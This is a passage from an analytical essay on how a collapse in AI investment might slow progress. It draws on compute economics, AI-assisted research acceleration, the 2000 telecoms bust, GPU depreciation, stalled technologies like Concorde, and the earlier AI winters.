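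Experiments use 90% of research compute, which suggests that algorithms don't improve for free. Researchers who can't run more tests can choose them more carefully, but they still need compute to try their ideas. Whitfill and colleagues also modelled algorithmic progress as depending on staff as well as experiments. With their numbers, r rises from 0.27 to about 0.37 if staff keep growing 1.6-fold a year, although a company with a flat budget would have trouble paying the extra staff.

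| What flat spending does to algorithmic progress | Pace ratio r |
|---|---|
| It slows in proportion to compute | 0.27 |
| It falls from Gundlach's large-scale rate to the small-scale rate | 0.34 |
| It slows, but research staff keep growing | 0.37 |
| It continues at threefold a year | 0.58 |

The last row is probably too optimistic because it assumes experiments are unnecessary. The first three rows give similar figures despite different assumptions, so about a third is a sensible guess for a period when spending is flat and AI helps researchers no more than it did in 2025.

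A company could partly offset the slowdown for a while by moving compute from experiments to final training runs. If it raised the share for final runs from 10% to 20%, it could double the compute for its next model and still keep eight of every nine experiments. That doubling would equal a little over five months of growth in training compute at the earlier rate of 4.5-fold a year. The company could repeat this only two or three times, and each time it would have fewer experiments for finding the next improvement.

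### Whether each dollar buys less

Each additional unit of compute adds less capability than the last. On Epoch's Capabilities Index, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 points from any starting level, so each further 15 points takes ten times as much compute as the previous 15. Steady progress has therefore required spending to multiply. The pace ratios above already account for this, but they would be too high if each tenfold increase were also adding fewer points than the one before.

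Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in October 2025 that something like this was happening in reinforcement learning. He estimated from charts OpenAI had published for its first reasoning models that it took about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model compute 100 times longer on each answer. Companies could afford huge increases at first because reinforcement learning had been a tiny part of the cost of training. But once it costs as much as pre-training, nobody can afford to multiply it by 10,000 again. Ord also thought that most of the benefit came from teaching models to make good use of longer answers, which add to the cost every time a model runs.

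The early gains were large. Lorica attributes much of o3's 22-point lead over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. If those points are on Epoch's index, as they appear to be, matching that lead through scale alone would have taken about 30 times more compute. This fits Ord's argument, because a method that starts out cheap can deliver one big improvement and then become expensive.

The slowdown that Ord's argument seemed to imply did not come in 2026. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index in November, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. But this doesn't show that Ord was wrong about reinforcement learning, because companies were improving pre-training at the same time. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that the other methods mostly harness intelligence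 that comes from pre-training.

OpenAI's pretraining loss fell sharply in 2026, but this does not show that money now buys more than it used to. The LessWrong writer gw suspects that OpenAI had built up more compute than its earlier pretraining runs could use, which then let it scale up several times in quick succession. If so, some of the progress in 2026 came from money that OpenAI had spent earlier, and a company can use up such a reserve only once.

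Outsiders can't settle the question, because companies publish very little about how much compute they put into reinforcement learning. Ord's worry about the cost of long answers looks weaker now. Jason Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. New chips are evidently much better at running agents than their raw speed suggests. According to an Epoch study described by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the price of a given level of AI performance is also falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. So a company that stopped increasing its spending could still afford longer answers from its models each year.

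### AI systems doing the research

Until recently, only humans looked for better algorithms. AI systems now do a good part of this work, and they could keep doing it even if investment stopped growing. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, after spending 11 weeks reviewing the company's internal performance data, compute and staffing and interviewing roughly 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

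Both numbers are uncertain. The acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR while preparing to sell shares to the public, though METR takes no payment for its evaluations. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The evaluators saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis may be the most important missing evidence for predicting the effects of a bust.

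If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps:

1. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside growth in training compute. To double the total on their own, they would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before.
2. Researchers' work is only one ingredient of better algorithms, and experiments are the other. If the two matter equally, the work has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
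3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra's guess for the present is about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold speed-up, close to Cotra's figure. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and the other evidence is weaker. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that this implies researchers' total output more than doubled, if the new code is as good as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree even with that estimate.

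Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers have become much faster has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments. Once he allows for this, AI's share of the acceleration drops below half. He uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which L is research labour, human or AI, and E is compute for research:

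speed of software progress ∝ L^0.55 × E^0.45

A tenfold rise in labour makes software progress about 3.5 times as fast if compute for research doesn't change, and ten times as fast if that compute also rises tenfold. By this formula, AI researchers would still be very useful in a bust, but would achieve only about a third of what they could with enough compute to test all their ideas.

The formula may still be too optimistic, because it sets no limit on how far extra labour can make up for missing experiments. If an idea can be judged only by training a large model, adding assistants without adding chips doesn't help. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how far labour can replace experiments was inconclusive. AI systems that do research also need chips to run. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding agents had grown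 a hundredfold in six months. In a bust, those agents would compete for chips with experiments, training runs and paying customers.

A bust would hardly matter to progress if AI could speed up its own improvement without any growth in money, staff or compute. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires a feedback loop in which better AI finds better algorithms, which in turn make better AI. They show that the loop is strong enough if:

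return to research × effect of AI capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

They put the first factor at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both been growing roughly threefold a year. The third is about 6.5, the number of points Epoch's index gains when effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.72). The second factor therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to make research at least 15% more productive.

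When Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared, AI's benefit to engineers was still unclear. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold benefit. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so even if the engineers were right, the benefit grew by only about 9% a point, which makes the product of the three factors about 0.6. Staff now report a twelvefold benefit. That would mean growth of at least 15% a point only if their models were no more than about 18 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the latest internal ones are probably further ahead.

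Cunningham and colleagues stress that this is a back-of-the-envelope result and that they have almost no direct evidence about the second factor. They think that factor has been rising, so the product could pass 1 fairly soon, but the product could also fall back. If AI helps with only some parts of the research, the other parts eventually limit overall progress. Some improvements also have a ceiling. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's full speed can become at most twice as fast.

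Researchers at METR had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and counted what the agents spent on computing. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress had roughly levelled off by the time a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. Agents have improved since then, and one small optimisation problem can't represent all of AI research, but the result suggests that a company in a bust couldn't simply replace its lost budget with more AI labour.

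The feedback loop could also be narrow, speeding up progress in programming and mathematics while judgement and learning on the job improve slowly. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than faster progress in everything. General cognitive capability requires all of these abilities, so even if r were above 1 for programming, an investment bust could still delay progress on the slower ones.

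## What the late-1990s internet bubble destroyed and what it left

The collapse of internet and telecoms investment after 2000 is a real case to set beside modelled estimates of how far a bust would slow AI. The record shows fairly clearly what such a bust destroys, but the comparison with AI is imperfect because the internet in 2000 was a much more finished technology than AI is now.

The Nasdaq index, which includes most large US technology companies, closed at a peak of 5,049 on 10 March 2000, about five times its level in mid-1995. By 9 October 2002 it had fallen 78%, to 1,114, and it didn't regain its peak until April 2015. Investors had bid up some companies that barely had a business. Commerce One reached a valuation of $21 billion on minimal revenue, according to *Everyone's wondering if, and when, the AI bubble will pop* (Smith, 2025).

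Spending fell too, so this was an investment bust as well as a crash. From 1995 to 2000, US businesses increased their investment in computers, communications equipment and software by an average of 24% a year, after adjusting for price changes. They cut it by nearly 11% in 2001. Growth was back to 21% by 2003, a quick recovery, but that overall figure doesn't show what happened in telecoms.

### The telecoms bust

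*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the telecoms boom from 1997 and traces it to changes in technology and regulation. A 1996 law had opened US telephone markets to new competitors, and engineers had learned to send dozens of colours of light down a single fibre, each carrying its own data. These changes made the market very hard to forecast, and the forecasts turned out badly wrong.

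The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko shows in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* how far network capacity outgrew demand. Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, the length of fibre in US long-distance networks grew fivefold, and better equipment increased what each fibre could carry 100-fold. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

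Odlyzko blames two mistakes. The industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months, when it was doubling about once a year. It then applied the inflated rate to the whole network, although the internet used only 10% of long-distance bandwidth at the end of 1997. Private data lines used 45% and were growing 40% a year, and voice calls used the other 45% and were growing 10% a year. Four years of growth at those rates gives:

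0.10 × 2^4 + 0.45 × 1.4^4 + 0.45 × 1.1^4 ≈ 4.0

So anyone with the 1997 figures could have predicted the fourfold rise almost exactly, but few people seem to have tried. In May 2000, the chief scientist of UUNET, the internet arm of the telecoms company WorldCom, said its network was growing tenfold a year, although his own slides showed sevenfold growth.

Global Crossing, which laid undersea cables, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 even though it had forecast demand correctly. It had planned for demand to double every year, but it had wrongly assumed that rivals would struggle to get the special fibre, ships and permits they needed.

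Noam (2006) puts the telecoms industry's debts worldwide at more than $1 trillion and the fall in its share values at $4 trillion. Capital investment dropped by half. There had been more than 60 bankruptcies in the sector by 2002, according to Communications of the ACM, and WorldCom's in July of that year was the largest in US history at the time. Suppliers did as badly as their customers. Smith reports that annual revenue at Ciena, which made equipment for fibre networks, fell from $1.6 billion to $300 million. US telecoms companies cut roughly a quarter of their jobs between 2001 and 2005.

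### What kept growing

People went on using the internet more and more throughout the bust.

| Measure | In 2000 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Internet users worldwide | About 400 million | About 1 billion (2005) |
| US online retail sales | About $28 billion | About $45 billion (2002) |
| US internet traffic per month, in terabytes | 20,000 to 35,000 | 80,000 to 140,000 (2002) |
| Global internet-protocol traffic per month, in terabytes | 84,000 | 1,477,000 (2004) |

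The US traffic figures are Odlyzko's estimates for December of each year. The global figures come from Cisco, a maker of network equipment, as reproduced in *Internet traffic*. Both series roughly doubled every year, with no sign of the crash.

Total revenues from telecoms services were also still rising, and wireless was booming, according to Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash*. The real crash was among the suppliers. When a carrier went bankrupt, its cables generally kept carrying traffic while its creditors worked out who owned them.

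Albergotti found that total US corporate research spending barely dipped after 2000, but Noam writes that research in telecoms, the industry that had gone bust, "withered". AI research is concentrated in the companies that an AI bust would hit hardest, so it would probably fare more like telecoms research than like corporate research as a whole.

### Dark fibre and its new owners

Telecoms companies had laid more than 80 million miles of fibre across the United States. By Smith's account, 85% to 95% of the fibre laid in the 1990s was still unused four years after the bubble burst. Engineers call such fibre dark because nobody has attached the equipment that sends light through it. According to Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery*, the research firm TeleGeography estimated that a tenth of the fibres carried traffic and that operators had lit only a tenth of the channels in those. This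 means that about 1% of potential capacity was in use.

Demand took a long time to catch up. If supply and demand were in balance in 1997, potential capacity at the end of 2001 was 500 ÷ 4 = 125 times what customers needed. Demand that doubled every year would have closed that gap in seven years, but growth slowed. According to Cablefax, TeleGeography later found that international capacity requirements had grown 22-fold in seven years, or about 56% a year. At that rate, closing the gap would take 11 years. These are rough sums, but they fit the account in Communications of the ACM that companies laid comparatively little new fibre for most of the following decade and that much of the old fibre was still unused when the decade ended.

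The market for fibre recovered well before the glut ended. By early 2006, prices were rising again and Google was taking an interest in dark fibre, according to *Light at End of Fiber Slump* (2006). Network Computing's *VoIP Lights Up "Dark Fiber"* attributes the recovery to consumers, who were signing up for broadband. The world had 209 million broadband users at the end of 2005, 37% more than a year earlier.

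By then, much of the network had changed hands. Level 3, a fibre company that survived the crash, had just bought its rival WilTel. American universities had rushed to buy cheap dark fibre for their research networks, which Corbato and Cotter (2005) attribute partly to the telecoms downturn. A subsidiary of the university network Internet2 had helped the universities buy more than 10,000 route miles. Many of the investors who had paid to lay the cables lost their money, but the cables improved the internet for the public.

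### Perez's theory of crashes

The economist Carlota Perez thinks this is how major technologies usually spread. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), she describes five revolutions since the 1770s: early factories, steam and railways, steel and electricity, oil and mass production, and computing. Each lasts about half a century and goes through the same phases.

1. During installation, investors discover the new technology and pay for its infrastructure. Eventually they lose interest in what companies earn and simply bet on rising share prices.
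2. The bubble bursts, and a recession follows. Governments rewrite the rules, and control passes from financiers to people who run businesses.
3. During deployment, companies spread the technology through the whole economy, using infrastructure that speculators overpaid for.

Britain's railway mania of the 1840s also ruined many investors but left a railway network that the country used for generations. Odlyzko quotes a story about a man whom a railway's promoters sent in 1844 to estimate its future traffic. He counted the sheep in a town on the day of its fair and assumed that the same number would turn up every day. He then doubled or trebled the result to allow for "development" and calculated that sheep alone would earn the railway a 15% return.

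The main criticism of Perez is that she fits the phases to history after the fact. She has only five cases, and she chose them because they transformed the economy, so they can't show how often a crash is followed by no such transformation. Her dates are also flexible. The crash of 2000 should have led to a golden age, but a worse financial crisis came in 2008, and she treated the two as parts of one long turning point. If a turning point can last that long, the theory is little help in predicting how long an AI bust would last. Perez has also described AI as a further development within the computing revolution. If so, her theory doesn't predict a separate AI crash and recovery.

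### An unfinished technology

By 2000 the internet already did most of the things that later made it valuable. People could send email, search the web and buy books, and they mainly lacked faster connections. Odlyzko argued that new technologies still take about a decade to spread widely, despite talk of "Internet time". In December 2002 he remarked that the internet was still too expensive to threaten Blockbuster, the video rental chain, which went bankrupt in 2010. Engineers did a lot of work in those eight years, but they already knew that films could be sent over a network.

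Like the internet after the bubble, today's AI models would still work if investment stopped tomorrow, and companies would go on finding uses for them. General cognitive capability is different because nobody has built it yet or knows exactly what is missing. The internet's recovery is therefore good evidence about the future use of existing AI, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone would eventually develop general capability.

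Revenue from customers also paid for the internet's improvement, which may not be true of leading AI models. Extra traffic was cheap to carry. Odlyzko put US backbone traffic in 2002 at about 100,000 terabytes a month, or roughly 300 gigabits a second. If carriers used 30% of the capacity they paid for, they needed about 1,000 gigabits a second, which cost about $2 billion a year at $150 a month per megabit. American customers, not counting households, were spending about $15 billion a year on internet connections, enough for traffic to keep doubling.

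AI developers have made progress by spending much more on each generation of models. The four largest buyers of AI chips, most commonly graphics processing units (GPUs), planned about $670 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from about $230 billion in 2024, according to *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026). Revenue from customers could keep existing models running through a bust, but it would have to be very large to keep spending growing at that rate.

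### Chips do not last like fibre

Fibre lasts for decades, and engineers can multiply its capacity by replacing the equipment at its ends. AI chips can't be upgraded this way, and people dispute how long they stay useful. Companies spread the cost of a chip over its expected life, so assuming a longer life makes their profits look better. Fortune (2025) reported that Michael Burry, an investor famous for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, estimated that big technology companies would understate this cost by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Amazon lengthened the assumed life of its servers from five years to six in 2024, then cut some of them back to five in 2025 because AI was developing so fast, according to filings quoted in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*.

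Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* argues that heat and electrical stress wear the chips out, and that much faster successors can make a three-year-old chip obsolete even if it still works. The evidence on wear now points the other way. Zeoli notes that Google's cloud business retired its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after their launch. At one US supercomputing centre, operators had to replace only 0.36% of A100 chips a year, and 0.82% of the newer H100s. (A widely repeated failure rate of 9% comes from Meta, which counted interruptions to a training run, most of which didn't require a new chip.)

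Obsolescence is a better argument, but rents in 2026 haven't supported it either. An H100 cost more than $8 an hour to rent in the summer of 2023. By October 2025, a one-year contract cost $1.70 an hour. It was back up to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reported that one trading platform quoted $3.28 in September, up 22% in a month. An index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Another Princeton piece, CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, had used weak rents as evidence that old chips are worth little, but the rise in rents has weakened that argument. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, has signed a contract running into 2029 for A100s, a 2020 design, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave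 proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

These rents reflect a shortage, though. 정 attributes the September rise to companies that couldn't get enough of the newer chips. A bust would end the shortage, and rents could then fall a long way before owners switched their chips off. Zeoli puts the cash cost of running an H100 at about $0.40 an hour, so the October rent could fall by 85% and still cover it. The owner might never earn back the purchase price, but if the owner went bankrupt, whoever bought the chip from the receivers could make a profit.

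An AI bust would leave plenty of cheap computing, but it wouldn't last as long as the cheap fibre left by the telecoms bust. Zeoli calculates that when the stock of chips grows 50% a year, 61% of them are two years old or younger. If chips run for seven to nine years, most of the stock would survive the first five years of a bust. But if new chips kept giving 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year, the rate in *From AGI to ASI*, a dollar would buy about 17 times as much computing after seven years as at the start of the bust, and the leftover chips would hardly matter. The buildings and power connections would last much longer, and may be AI's closest equivalent to dark fibre.

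### Whether there is a glut

AI computing was scarce in 2026. That spring, SemiAnalysis found that rental capacity was sold out for every type of chip and that customers had booked everything due to come online until August or September. SemiAnalysis sells price data and helps arrange rentals, so it benefits from an active market, but the other price reports broadly agree with it.

Amazon has been storing racks of Nvidia chips in warehouses because some of its data centres don't yet have the power to run them, according to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026). Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion worth of them in August alone. These "dark GPUs" have little in common with dark fibre, which went unused because it had no customers.

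This is a real difference from 2000, but it is less reassuring than it looks, because people also thought capacity was short during the telecoms boom. Jack Grubman, the best-known telecoms analyst of the time, wrote that bandwidth would be "chronically scarce". *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) explains that the crash came when investors realised how far capacity, including what was still under construction, exceeded traffic.

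Part of today's demand also depends on investors' money, much as Ciena's customers relied on borrowed money. SemiAnalysis lists fundraising by Anthropic, OpenAI and newer AI companies among the reasons for the shortage. If the fundraising stopped, those companies would want fewer chips just as earlier orders were arriving, and the chips in Amazon's warehouses would look much more like dark fibre. The present shortage shows that AI companies haven't yet overbuilt as wildly as the telecoms companies did, but it doesn't rule out their doing so later.

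### Technologies that stalled

The internet is the usual example for reassuring AI investors because it recovered after 2000. Some impressive technologies, such as supersonic passenger flight, more or less faded away once the heavy spending ended.

Britain and France agreed to build Concorde in 1962, and it began carrying passengers in 1976. The US Congress stopped funding an American rival in 1971, and the Soviet rival carried passengers for less than a year. Only 14 Concordes entered service, all with the two countries' national airlines. They burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet, and their sonic booms kept them from flying supersonically over land in the United States and many other countries. The last ones retired in 2003, and no airline has flown passengers faster than sound since.

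Crewed Moon landings stopped even more abruptly. NASA landed astronauts on the Moon six times between July 1969 and December 1972, and nobody has walked there since. The agency's share of the US federal budget fell from a peak of more than 4% in 1966 to below 1% by the mid-1970s.

The Moon programme also suggests that a bust can erase knowledge. In 2013, NASA engineers took apart an old F-1, the main engine of the Saturn V Moon rocket, partly to find out how its builders had made it work. The drawings had survived, but the builders had adjusted each engine by hand and hadn't written everything down. AI researchers also have much know-how that isn't in any paper, such as how to rescue a large training run that is going wrong. The models and code would be easier to preserve than a rocket factory, if somebody kept copies.

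Comparing the internet with Concorde and the Moon programme suggests what to look for when judging whether a technology will stall, though three hand-picked cases can't show how often technologies do. The internet had hundreds of millions of users, its costs were falling fast, and thousands of companies could each improve a small piece of it. Concorde never had enough seats for more than a few thousand regular customers, and building more of the planes wouldn't have changed the physics of drag. The Moon programme's only customer was the US government, which mainly wanted to beat the Soviet Union there and had done so.

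Existing AI clearly resembles the internet, because it has a great many paying users and the price of a given level of performance is falling quickly. The effort to build more capable models looks more like the Moon programme, since each step costs more than the last and only a few organisations can afford it. Customers might also decide that existing models are good enough, much as airline passengers decided that seven hours to New York was fast enough.

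However, AI differs from both stalled technologies because its next step keeps getting cheaper even while nobody is taking it. If hardware improved 1.5-fold a year, a training run that costs $10 billion now would cost about $170 million in ten years, even with no better methods. Hundreds of companies and dozens of governments could afford that. The cost of going to the Moon did not fall in a comparable way. This makes a stall of several decades much less likely for AI, as long as chips keep improving, which depends partly on people buying them. It also assumes that the next step requires a larger training run and not a new idea.

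## What happened to AI research when its funding collapsed before

Funders have lost patience with AI twice before, in the AI winters of the 1970s and the late 1980s. Those winters are the most direct evidence on Piper's fourth premise, that a bust does not erase what people have learned. Researchers came out of both with most of the ideas behind the present boom. But they also benefited because demand from outside AI kept making computers cheaper, and an AI bust today might slow the fall in prices.

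### Machine translation and the first winter

Machine translation lost its funding first. US defence, science and intelligence agencies had paid for about a decade of work on translating Russian into English when they asked a committee, ALPAC, to review it. The committee concluded in *Language and Machines* (1966) that useful machine translation did not exist and was not in prospect. Hutchins (1996) summarises its reasons in *ALPAC*. Readers found the raw output slow and painful, and when a Georgetown University team had people correct it, the job cost more and took slightly longer than ordinary translation. The government also had enough translators. One agency had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month.

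ALPAC put the total spending at $20 million, though Hutchins thinks American research on machine translation received only $12 million to $13 million of that. US government support then largely stopped for about 20 years. A few projects carried on, including one at Wayne State University until 1972 and one at the University of Texas until 1975. Peter Toma, a former member of the Georgetown team, turned his system into a commercial product, Systran, which the US Air Force adopted in 1970. But little in today's translation programs comes from these systems and their hand-written rules. IBM researchers started again in the late 1980s with statistical methods borrowed from speech recognition, and neural networks later replaced those.

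Disappointment then spread to AI as a whole. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, had predicted that machines would be able to do every human job in an organisation in "much less than 25 years". By the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council was worried that British AI wasn't delivering, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). It asked Sir James Lighthill, a mathematician from outside the field, for what it called an unbiased view. But the historian Thomas Haigh, in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM), says the council wanted to justify withdrawing its money from Donald Michie's machine intelligence laboratory at Edinburgh. Lighthill's 1973 report supported industrial automation and the study of the brain, but opposed ambitious attempts to unite the two in a science of machine intelligence. The government didn't fund British AI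 generously again until 1983, through the Alvey programme.

In the United States, most AI funding came from DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. In 1969, Congress had told the department to stop funding research without a direct military use. George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977, demanded deliverables and milestones from AI researchers who had never had to promise any. Roland and Shiman (2002) report in *Strategic Computing* that basic research fell from about 60% of the agency's computing budget in the early 1970s to 42% in 1980. DARPA also ended a speech-recognition programme after spending $3 million a year on it for five years.

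Haigh doubts that the funding cuts of the 1970s amounted to an AI winter. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, and nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international conference in 1977. He thinks the cuts fell mostly on a few elite laboratories, whose members later wrote the memoirs. Membership figures measure interest, not research budgets, so the cuts may still have hurt. But the 1970s are a weak test of whether knowledge survives a funding collapse, because the number of people with that knowledge was growing.

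### The collapse of expert systems

The second winter was more severe because it followed a bigger boom. In the 1980s companies rushed to buy expert systems, programs made of hundreds of if-then rules that engineers wrote after interviewing specialists. The computer maker DEC used one to work out which parts each customer's order needed, and said that this system and a related one saved it more than $40 million a year. Start-ups sold expensive computers called Lisp machines, designed for the programming language that most AI researchers used. Japan launched its Fifth Generation project in 1982, and American fear of falling behind helped DARPA launch its Strategic Computing programme the next year. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), US federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988.

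In 1984 Drew McDermott, a Yale professor, told a conference of AI researchers that in the worst case DARPA's self-driving vehicles and Japan's project would fail, the start-ups would all fold, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects to get funding. Haigh quotes him in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM.

The market for Lisp machines collapsed from 1987, after cheaper general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun caught up with them. Businesses found that software meant to replace experts needed other experts to maintain it, and by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff doing this work. DARPA gave up on its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987. Its Strategic Computing program ended quietly on 30 June 1993, after ten years and, by Roland and Shiman's count, just over $1 billion in spending. Japan had ended the main phase of its Fifth Generation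 project in 1992, after spending roughly $400 million.

Enthusiasm for AI fell faster than its funding. Federal AI funding was still rising in 1988, but DARPA's budget for basic information sciences, which included basic AI research, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. Haigh thinks the slump lasted two decades. By 2010, authors mentioned AI less than a third as often as they had at the peak, and no AI researcher won the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, between 1995 and 2010.

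People kept using the AI systems that already worked after investors lost enthusiasm, as they did with the internet after 2000. The National Research Council cites a 1997 estimate that more than 12,000 expert systems were in use, and it counted more than 900 new AI-related US patents in 1996, up from about 100 in 1985. However, more expert systems would not have led to general cognitive capability.

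### What came out of the winters

Much of the method behind present AI dates from the winters or the years around them.

| Year | Advance | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Backpropagation, in Paul Werbos's doctoral thesis | Harvard |
| 1975 | Statistical recognition of continuous speech | Carnegie Mellon, later IBM |
| 1980 | The neocognitron, a forerunner of convolutional networks | NHK, Japan's public broadcaster |
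| 1986 | The paper that made backpropagation widely known | UC San Diego and Carnegie Mellon |
| 1988 | Temporal-difference learning, a basis of reinforcement learning | GTE, a US telephone company |
| 1989 | A convolutional network that read handwritten postcodes | AT&T's Bell Labs |
| 1992 | A program that taught itself backgammon by temporal-difference learning | IBM |
| 2003 | A neural network language model | University of Montreal |

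Backpropagation calculates how much each weight in a neural network contributed to an error, so that training can correct it. Developers still train every large language model this way. A convolutional network checks every part of an image for the same small patterns. In temporal-difference learning, a program revises its estimate of how well it is doing as later events prove it too high or too low, so it can learn before the final result.

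Universities did some of this work, but a surprising amount came from telephone companies, a broadcaster and IBM, none of which depended on selling AI. The slump may have helped. Haigh argues in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the loss of faith in the dominant approaches made room for new ones. Neural networks had gained little from the previous boom. The most widely used AI textbook of the time didn't mention them, and a rival textbook from 1983 dismissed them in two sentences. Researchers who wanted to work on them often called their subject machine learning or pattern recognition instead.

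The table supports Piper's premise, but it is biased evidence because nobody can list the good ideas that were permanently lost. It also shows how long a good idea can go unnoticed. Werbos described how to train a neural network by backpropagation 12 years before the method became well known. Neural networks had been out of favour since 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book about their limitations, and this delayed the method's recognition more than a shortage of money did.

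The winters also interrupted work that later turned out to matter. DARPA didn't fund speech recognition on a large scale again until 1984, eight years after its first programme ended. IBM continued the research in the meantime and hired James and Janet Baker, who had developed the statistical method at Carnegie Mellon. Research on self-driving vehicles was disrupted less, because a Carnegie Mellon team that DARPA had also funded carried on after the agency dropped its flagship project.

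### Chips that other people paid for

Even a well-funded neural network researcher in 1989 would have had a computer far too slow for the networks that came later. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates how many operations it took to train 19 well-known systems built between 1952 and 2010. That number doubled about every 21 months, or grew tenfold about every six years. From 2010 it doubled about every six months.

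Neither winter is visible in the series. That is weak evidence that the winters did no harm, because the series averages only one system every three years (19 in 58 years) and could easily miss a lull of several years. The growth rate is more informative. Compute doubled every 21 months, close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Researchers therefore got most of their extra compute from better chips and very little from bigger budgets. That doubling time is equivalent to growth of about 1.5-fold a year, and *From AGI to ASI* suggests AI companies would get the same growth today if their spending stopped rising. Flat spending would therefore return AI to the conditions of 1952 to 2010, at least for compute.

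Speech recognition shows how much researchers could gain by waiting for faster computers. In the late 1970s the Bakers had a program that recognised 1,000 words, but an IBM mainframe took about an hour to decode one sentence. If the sentence took five seconds to say, the computer was 720 times too slow to keep up. With computer speed doubling every 21 months, closing that gap would take about 17 years, until some time between 1992 and 1996. In late 1993 the Bakers, who by then had their own company, realised that desktop computers would soon be fast enough, and they released a successful dictation program in 1997. The dates match partly by luck, since methods had also improved and a desktop computer is not a mainframe. Still, a decade of generous funding for speech research could not have produced a fast enough desktop computer in 1985.

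Progress in neural networks was similarly delayed. In 2012 a team at the University of Toronto trained a convolutional network that easily beat all its rivals at recognising photographs, which set off the present era of AI. At the rate Sevilla and colleagues found, compute would have grown about 8,000-fold between the postcode reader of 1989 and 2012. Spending ten times more on computing would have brought any given level of compute forward by about six years. Researchers had also been trying neural networks on graphics chips since about 2005, so greater interest might have produced the 2012 result a few years earlier. A delay of five to ten years therefore seems a reasonable guess, much less than the 38 years between Werbos's thesis and the Toronto network.

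AI researchers paid for almost none of this hardware progress. The US government, which funded most of their work, owned more than half of the country's computers in the 1950s but only 5% by 1975, according to Roland and Shiman. Businesses bought most of the rest, and households later bought computers too. The Toronto team used two Nvidia graphics cards designed for video games. Demand for faster games and spreadsheets improved AI's prospects regardless of how much funding AI received.

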